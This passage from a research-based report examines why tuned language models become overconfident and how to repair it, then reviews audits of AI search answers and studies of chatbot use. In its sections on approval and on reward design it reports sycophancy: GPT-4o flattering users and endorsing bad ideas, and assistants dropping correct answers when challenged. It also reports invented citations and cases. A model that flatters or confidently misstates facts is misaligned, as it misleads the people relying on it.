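The source of the bias is less clear. Preference datasets seldom include numerical confidence, so raters probably did not teach the bias directly. The reward models may have learned to score assured prose higher and then generalised this to numerical confidence. In 2022, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to a related preference among trainers for longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

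### Preference collapse

Even an unbiased reward model can make a tuned model too certain. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A model that reflected their views would give A 70% of the probability it divides between the two. But A has the higher score, so a model earns the most reward by always choosing A. Preference collapse is the name for this excess:

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) > P(rater prefers A to B)

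In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They found ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 in four models that had gone through preference training. These results fit their explanation but do not rule out others, because they did not vary the amount of collapse and measure how calibration changed. They also chose poorly calibrated models, leaving out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

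In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how the preferred option developed from layer to layer in base and tuned models. When the two models gave the same answer, their internal predictions were similar, but the tuned model's final confidence was higher. When they gave different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Tuning had evidently raised confidence in some answers without much change in how the model reached them. The comparison does not show whether preference training or another stage of tuning caused this.

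Avoiding preference collapse would not by itself produce calibrated answers. If 70% of raters prefer an answer because it is well written, a probability of 70% is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Approval and agreement

Rewarding approval can also teach a model to agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when users questioned them. In human preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a false belief over one that corrected it.

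Sycophancy and overconfidence can both arise when the reward depends more on an answer's appeal to the rater than on its truth, even though a sycophantic model can seem underconfident when it gives up a right answer. Sycophancy may also make overconfident falsehoods harder to detect, since asking "Are you sure?" can make the model withdraw true and false answers alike.

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which might have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automatic evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert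 testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode shows that users' short-term approval can be a poor test of a model that answers questions, but not how much the ratings contributed, because the update included several other changes.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

One repair makes the reward depend on how well the model judges its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, then rewarded it by this formula:

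R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model does best by stating 60%. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p, so a more reliable answer earns more on average than a less reliable one. The model therefore can't earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer and predicting that it is wrong.

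Not every penalty has this property. If the log loss replaced the Brier score, the same answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove their result for certain bounded penalties, but the log loss is unbounded.

They compared this reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, starting both times from the base model Qwen2.5 7B. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires information from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions:

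| Training | Right, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model did badly here because it had to state its confidence in words. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

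The new reward also lengthened responses from 92 to 249 tokens on average, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Leaving out the analysis reduced the length to 113 tokens and still gave an ECE of 0.09. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted one another.

Such a reward requires known correct answers, so it can teach a model to judge its answers to quiz questions or mathematics problems. Researchers can hope that the ability carries over to a user's question about a contract, but the reward does not provide the source of truth that OpenAI lacked for most conversations.

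### Softer training targets

Label smoothing is a simpler repair that changes the target during supervised tuning. Normally the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the targets become:

correct token: 1 − β + β/K; every other token: β/K

With four options and a rate of 0.1, the correct option has a target of 92.5% and the other three have 2.5% each. Becoming completely certain now increases the model's training loss.

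In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) applied label smoothing while tuning Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on example answers. Calibration improved with almost no effect on accuracy, but the benefit was much smaller for Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers attribute this to the combination of a small network and a large vocabulary, which limits how concentrated the model's predictions can become. Smoothing also needs more memory when the vocabulary is large, so they wrote software to reduce memory use.

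Smoothing lowers the model's confidence in facts it knows as well as in its guesses. Wang and colleagues therefore applied smoothing, or a similar restraint, only to examples the model already predicted well. This reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 57% on average compared with ordinary tuning. Deleting a quarter of the familiar examples instead improved calibration on one set of questions but worsened it on another.

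Smoothing seems to help less once preference training has made a model overconfident. Xiao and colleagues compared it with other repairs on a preference-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 3,000 exam questions with correct answers:

| Repair | Right, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, a different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Temperature | 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.068 |
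| Label smoothing | 63.7% | 0.190 | 0.101 |
| Further tuning on the answers | 64.1% | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Tuning on questions and answers, with a calibration penalty | 83.4% | 0.090 | 0.081 |

Further tuning did best on similar questions, but on the test with different questions it was no better than changing the temperature, which takes far less computation. The last row shows that training the model more thoroughly on the subject greatly increased accuracy but left more calibration error than lighter tuning did. Tests of conversational quality suggest that these repairs mostly preserved what preference training had achieved, with small gains and losses depending on the model.

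### Using the model from before tuning

Since base models are often better calibrated, several repairs bring back part of the base model. The most direct is model merging, which in its simplest form sets each weight to (1 − λ) × base + λ × tuned, where λ is the tuned model's share. Hu and colleagues mainly used a variant that blends along an arc instead of a straight line. With Llama 3.1 8B and a λ of 0.7, the merged model answered 33.0% of questions correctly on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. The merged model's ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model.

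Merging takes no further training, and it raised accuracy by more than four points over the tuned version for Gemma 3 models with 12 or 27 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found the best blends by trying many values of λ, but an even blend also worked well across their tests. However, a larger share of the base model makes the blend worse at following instructions and more likely to produce toxic text, so a developer would have to repeat the safety tests. Users of closed models cannot merge them, because they lack the weights.

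Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass of tuning on familiar facts, then penalised the model for moving far from that copy's predictions while it learned new facts. This self-distillation reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Updating only the network's attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether either method improves calibration.

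A developer can also leave the tuned model alone and use the base model only to estimate confidence. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, gave the tuned model's answer to the base model and took the average probability that the base model assigned to its tokens. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was:

| Questions | Tuned model's probabilities | Stated confidence | Base model's probabilities | Temperature set with known answers |
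|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

Across five datasets and three model families, the method reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best alternatives that didn't use known answers. But the error remained large on three of the four datasets in the table, and a temperature chosen using known answers did better on all four. The method also requires running a second model on every answer. A small added component that approximates the base model's internal state avoids most of this extra computation, and reduced ECE by 35.3%.

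Dual-Align, a method by Luo and colleagues, uses the base model only once, to choose a single temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence closer to the base model's. This step requires questions but not their correct answers. When the two models disagree, the base model has little confidence in the tuned model's answer, so that confidence is a poor target. The method instead compares how steadily each model settles on its own answer from layer to layer. On multiple-choice questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9% and that of Gemma 3 27B from 23.8% to 5.2%, without changing any of their answers.

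Because the answers stay the same, a user of an answer engine would notice a difference only if the product displayed the corrected confidence or withheld doubtful answers. To withhold answers, the developer would still have to choose a confidence threshold.

### Whether deployed models abstain more

At least one company has released a model that abstains much more than its predecessor. In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions:

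| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model was two percentage points less accurate but made about a third as many errors. GPT-5-mini abstained even more often in the comparison by Kalai and colleagues, so the exact figure depends on how the test is run. OpenAI did not isolate which training change caused the difference.

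But training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining on AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes unanswerable questions and is cited by Damani and colleagues. Right-or-wrong rewards could explain this. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 also abstained too little. Larger models did not always abstain more on Jung and Gonen's invented terms.

These tests used different questions and instructions, so their results do not establish a trend. They do show that more capable models have not reliably abstained more, and that developers' choices can change the abstention rate a great deal. Companies could make progress easier to follow by testing each new model on the same questions and publishing how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. The abstention rate alone is not enough, because a model can raise it by declining questions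 it would have answered correctly.

### Is overconfidence inherent in tuning?

The comparison by Damani and colleagues is the best evidence that it is not. They trained the same base model on the same questions with two different rewards, and the ECE was 0.37 with one and 0.03 with the other. The prompts also differed, because only the second model was told to analyse its uncertainty. But giving the first model the same instructions lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the difference came from the reward.

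But rewards cannot fully explain overconfidence, because supervised tuning can also produce it without a reward model. Wang and colleagues observed this with familiar facts, and Huang and colleagues with general instructions. Tan and colleagues found worse calibration after each type of tuning in Olmo 2, a model whose developers published versions from successive stages. These results are hard to reconcile with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which supervised tuning did little harm to calibration, and with their theory that minimising log loss favours calibration. A likely reason is that the theory concerns questions like those in training, while tuning often repeats a small set of examples many times and researchers then test the model on other kinds of questions.

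Current tuning methods often make models overconfident, but this is avoidable. Developers can reduce overconfidence by rewarding accurate confidence, including examples of abstention in the training data, or stopping before the model becomes certain of everything in a small dataset. The methods that worked best in these experiments relied on questions with known answers. When an answer is hard to check, the reward still depends on how convincing the answer is to a rater or another model.

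## Audits of answer engines in public use

Public answer engines now use retrieval as well as tuning to reduce false answers. Retrieval gives the tuned model documents to answer from. Since early 2023, outsiders have audited these products by asking them questions and checking the replies and the links.

### How a question becomes a cited answer

Companies publish few details, but retrieval usually takes five steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

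The system first rewrites the user's message as a search query. If someone asks about ibuprofen and then types "and with wine?", the system needs to search for ibuprofen and alcohol. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports Google's explanation that its AI Overviews may run several searches for one question. A bad rewrite can lose a detail, such as the user's country, or keep a false assumption. One of NPR's test questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. A search for those words is more likely to return pages that blame Ukraine.

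Next, a search engine looks for matching pages. The right page may be missing because its publisher blocks automated readers or because nobody has written it yet, and an old page may match better than a new one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters and the European Broadcasting Union, includes an example in which the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu. The reply mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

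The system then selects passages, typically by how closely they match the query, because most of any page is irrelevant to the question. This method can select a joke, as when Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and presented a comic segment from Radio France as reporting. It can also select a passage without the sentence that qualified it on the original page.

In the fourth step, the model composes an answer from the question, the passages and what it retains from training. It can misread a passage, conflate two or fill a gap with material from its training. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an Overview that stated there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although the website it cited listed him as a member.

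Finally, the system attaches citations, either while composing the answer or by matching pages to the finished text. A link can lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, or to one that doesn't exist. The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes ChatGPT linking to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.

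Auditors see only the question, the answer and the links, so they often cannot tell which step failed. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), the researcher Nelson Liu pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how often a model relied on search results and how often on its training.

### Supported and true

Retrieval changes a model's task from recalling a fact to faithfully reporting what a document states. This helps most with details that the training text barely covers. It also lets someone who doesn't know the answer check the model's response against the cited page.

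An answer that accurately reports its source will still be wrong if the source is wrong or out of date. In reply to a Canadian broadcaster, Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 article it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. Reliable publishers can also be wrong. In June 2025 the *Telegraph* and an Australian news site repeated a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the story then filled search results and chatbots presented it as fact.

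An answer can also be true but unsupported, if the model reproduces a fact correctly from its training data and links to a page that never mentions it. A user who follows the link cannot tell this answer from an invented one. Errors can also occur when the cited source is correct. In May 2025, a Finnish broadcaster asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, and it named Francis, who had died in April, although a page it cited had the correct information.

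Support from cited sources is therefore a proxy for truth, though probably a better one than a rater's impression of an answer. As with WebGPT, a model rewarded for support can do well by choosing convincing passages. Retrieval reduces objective drift when good documents exist and the model reports them faithfully. Audits that measure only support can test whether the model reports documents faithfully, but not whether good documents exist.

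### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four products in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid annotators then judged whether the links next to each sentence fully supported it, and whether each link supported its sentence:

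| Engine | Sentences fully supported | Links that supported their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The usually quoted average of 51.5% does not represent any of the four engines well. It would be 65% without YouChat, which rarely cited anything. One answer repeated the Bard demonstration's error about the James Webb telescope and cited a NASA page that reported only that the telescope had confirmed a planet's existence.

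Annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed. YouChat's answers got the highest ratings and Bing Chat's the lowest, even though Bing Chat's links were the most accurate and YouChat's the least. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, so its links were usually right, but the copied text did not always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests a risk in training models on ratings of helpfulness. The researchers stressed that they had measured whether users could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true.

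In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify an article from an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to every tool, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. They got more than 60% of the queries wrong and seldom declined to answer. Paid versions confidently gave wrong answers more often than free ones, and some tools invented links. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations.

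Tracing an excerpt to its source has an indisputable right answer, which is rare in such audits, but it is an unusual request. The comparison also favours ordinary search, because the researchers used only excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results. The test therefore shows that the tools failed at a task that was possible, but not how often Google would have failed on randomly chosen excerpts.

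In NewsGuard's regular tests with false news stories, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the rate at which they gave false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard blamed web search, which let the models answer questions about recent events but sometimes drew on unreliable sites. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the models sometimes mistook Russian propaganda sites for the established publications they imitated. The timing fits NewsGuard's explanation, but the companies also replaced their models during that year, so search may not be the only cause.

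The broadcasters' study was much larger. In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. A "significant" issue was one that could materially mislead a user:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | With a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
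| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline figure of 45% includes answers whose facts were right but whose links were missing or irrelevant, so it is not a rate of factual error. Gemini differed from the other assistants mostly in these sourcing problems. The four assistants were nearly equal in accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22% of answers. Leaving sourcing aside, results varied more by question than by assistant. Significant issues appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Old and new reports of the death toll gave different numbers, and the models often combined them.

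Two features of the design may have raised the figures. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users do, and the journalists were judging how a possible competitor had treated their employer's work. The study also had no human comparison. A newspaper's summary of a rival's reporting would contain errors too, but neither this study nor an earlier BBC study measured how many. The Decoder had made this objection to the earlier study, suggesting that the BBC add independent reviewers and count how often people make similar mistakes.

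The same design makes comparisons over time more useful. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although the first test used paid versions of some products and the second used free ones. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all.

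### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Three audits of AI Overviews from 2026 reached very different figures for the share of statements that the cited pages supported:

| Audit | Questions | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google searches | 89% |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 57% |

The highest figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. For 40 days in March and April, their software ran searches that were popular in the United States, 55,393 in total. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages the Overview cited. About one claim in nine lacked support:

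- 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages. One was that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from a particular seller.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. An Overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

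People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98. But the pipeline could not read social media or video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also changed by the time the software read them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. The 11.0% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for these searches, about half of which were about sport. An unsupported claim may still be true, as the one about Coachella tickets could be.

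The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with the SimpleQA questions at the request of the *New York Times*. It ran the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, and again in early 2026, when Gemini 3 did. The share of Overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct ones, the share containing at least one unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the second round, only 39% of all Overviews were what Oumi called "trustworthy", meaning both correct and fully supported.

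Oumi's blog post also describes the unsupported third of all claims as hallucinated. Under the definition used here, a hallucination has to be false, but Oumi checked only whether answers were correct on the point the question asked about, not whether the additional claims were true. It compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so a fact in the next paragraph of the same page could count as unsupported. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that did the checking, so it has an interest in finding a problem, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong. The rise from 37% to 56% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone, because Oumi used the same method both times.

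Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured support and accuracy separately on the same answers. In September they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test for which physicians had written marking criteria. An Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. A classifier found support for 47% of the cited statements, but the researchers raised the estimate to 57% (95% confidence interval 45 to 69%) after finding that the classifier was stricter than people. One parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

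Another language model graded the Overviews for accuracy against the physicians' criteria and gave them 54% of the available points. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and only 11% were for incorrect statements. Physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one of these claims. When a question described an emergency, though, the Overview recommended care with appropriate urgency 95% of the time.

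Support and accuracy had almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39% for those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues give three possible reasons. The pages may be outdated or differ from medical consensus, the model may answer mainly from its training, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Measurement error could also hide a modest relationship, since the classifier disagreed with people on about a fifth of statements. Running Gemini on the same questions with and without retrieval would help separate these explanations, but only Google can do this with the version used in search.

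The way Xu and colleagues checked claims explains their much higher rate of support better than the subject does. They searched all the pages an Overview cited for each claim, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to the particular statement. Support was 95% even in Xu and colleagues' health category, although it had only 74 Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues' health questions were also much longer than typical searches, averaging 44 words, and support was lower for the more complex ones. A reader is more likely to find a fact by searching eight cited pages than by clicking the link beside it, but clicking the link is probably closer to ordinary use.

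The two studies also disagree about the quality of the pages. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible on average than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the first three results. For health questions, Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often than the top five results did, and government and academic sites less often. People mostly read the top few results, so comparing Overviews with those is a better test of whether Overviews have improved what people see.

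### Compared with ordinary search

Few audits examine what a person would have found without an answer engine, but NPR and NewsGuard did so in July 2026. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. Three of the search engines also showed AI summaries often enough to analyse.

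The six chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All of them, and Google's AI Overview, rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The search engines' AI summaries corrected most of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's usually corrected the story, while Bing's usually did not.

For the comparison with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning a chatbot answer or summary that did nothing to challenge the false story, or a page of search results in which every relevant link repeated it uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots did better than ordinary search and the summaries did worse.

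The measure is lenient towards search engines, because one accurate link among nine false ones was enough to pass, even if a user would never have clicked on it. This makes the chatbots' result more impressive, and the easier standard for links may partly explain the summaries' poor result. The sample was also small, especially for Bing, which showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions. NPR's test is still the best evidence that an answer engine can serve people better than a list of links on some questions, and that two products using the same company's models can differ. Google's Gemini chatbot and its Overviews are separate products, so an audit of one is poor evidence about the other.

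A strict test of whether an answer corrects a false claim can also treat different failures as the same. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer included a note in its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found. NPR did not count this as a correction, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misled.

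The availability of good sources probably explains some of the variation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others found that fact-checking articles may help models considerably once the articles are in the training data. But in August, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published its checks.

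Answers can also change from one day to the next, which a single round of testing will miss. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots repeatedly made less conspicuous errors, presenting outdated policies as current and giving rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. Each of these statements could have been a faithful report of some official page.

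### Hard questions and replaced models

Companies object that auditors choose difficult or unusual questions. Google said the questions in NPR's test were rare and that SimpleQA did not represent what people search for. The Decoder notes that OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that at least one model had failed, but also calculates that a 9% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers an hour on Google. That calculation is unjustified because most searches are nothing like SimpleQA's questions.

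The direction of the error is uncertain, though. SimpleQA is hard for a model working from memory, but each question has a short, settled answer that a search engine may find easily, unlike a question about which of two treatments for back pain to choose. Not all the audits used artificial questions. The broadcasters took theirs from their audiences, and Xu and colleagues used actual searches. Agnoli and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the shorter health questions and reached the same main conclusions. Google could resolve the uncertainty by having independent experts check a random sample of the Overviews it has shown.

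Another objection is that the products change faster than researchers can publish. The broadcasters tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has changed the model behind its search answers since the last of the 2026 audits. Old error rates are therefore poor estimates of current ones, but the audits can still show which problems persist. Outdated information, for example, appeared in the audits of both 2025 and 2026.

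Companies also repair specific answers that auditors criticize. After NPR shared its failed queries, Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These repairs help anyone who asks the same questions, but an audit that reuses published questions may measure the repairs rather than how well the engine answers similar questions. Auditors therefore need new questions of the same kind each time, plus a few old ones to check whether earlier repairs have lasted.

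### Three cases

A single case can show in detail how an answer engine failed and what followed, but it cannot establish how often answer engines fail, because people share the funniest and most harmful failures.

The glue-on-pizza answer of May 2024 shows how retrieval can fail at several steps in a row. The search found an unsuitable page, the system selected a roughly 11-year-old joke from it, and the model presented the joke as advice to mix some non-toxic glue into the sauce. An audit that checked only whether the source supported the answer would have passed it. Probably nobody was at much risk, since most people know not to eat glue, but the same errors could produce bad advice on a subject readers know less about.

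In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court in 2023 that cited several decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research and later explained that he had taken it for a kind of search engine. The version he used could not search for sources, so it produced text resembling legal citations, complete with courts and dates. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars, largely because they had stood by the cases after the other side could not find them. The case illustrates the original mismatch, in which a user took a text generator for a reference work. It is weaker evidence about products that search, which can more easily avoid inventing cases but may still misreport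 real ones.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a chatbot that misstated the policy it linked to. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a funeral, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The linked page correctly said that he could not. The airline refused the refund and argued, among other things, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

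The tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's, because the airline had put it on its website, and found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot itself could assert anything. The case is not evidence about the reliability of language models, because the chatbot's answers predate the release of ChatGPT and the decision does not establish that a language model wrote them.

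## Studies of how people use and trust the answers

A wrong answer does most of its harm when somebody believes it. Audits of answer engines count errors but not the people who act on them, so judging the harm also requires knowing how users treat the answers. Users may accept an answer because the engine gave it, or treat it as a lead to check elsewhere. Usage records and browsing data cover ordinary life but seldom show what people believed. Experiments measure belief more directly, but usually with questions that participants have no personal reason to care about.

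### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to classify a large sample of conversations by topic and purpose. They estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Over about a year, the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, according to Search Engine Journal, while the share about writing fell from 36% to 24%. Practical guidance stayed at around 29%. At roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, about 600 million were requests for information. Chatterji and colleagues called seeking information "a very close substitute for web search".

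United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were meant to ask something, 40% to have the model carry out a task and 11% to express thoughts or feelings.

The shift from requests for writing to requests for information affects how easily people can check the result. David Deming, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" requests involve summarising, critiquing, shortening or translating a text. The user often has the original to compare with the result. Deming's example of a more personal request was a 65-year-old with a hurt hamstring who wants stretches. That person has nothing to compare the answer with.

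Most of the research team worked at OpenAI, and the data cover only consumer accounts. The figures are shares of a growing total, so people may have been sending more writing requests even as the share of such requests fell. Most importantly, the records show what people asked but don't show whether they believed the replies.

### News, search and the links nobody clicks

News is a small part of this use. The Reuters Institute's report on digital news (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10%, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), but only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that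 this use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

People who use chatbots to follow the news most often ask follow-up questions (42%), and 33% check the reliability of news sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Such checking ranked especially high where press freedom is low, as in Turkey, or where people distrust the news, as in Hungary. These users rely on the chatbot to check other sources, so they may not catch its own errors. Only 4% regularly click through to the original source, according to Ground News' *Reuters Report Shows Slow Adoption of AI News Chatbots*.

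The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, rather than relying on people's own accounts of their habits. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% without one. They clicked a source inside the summary 1% of the time.

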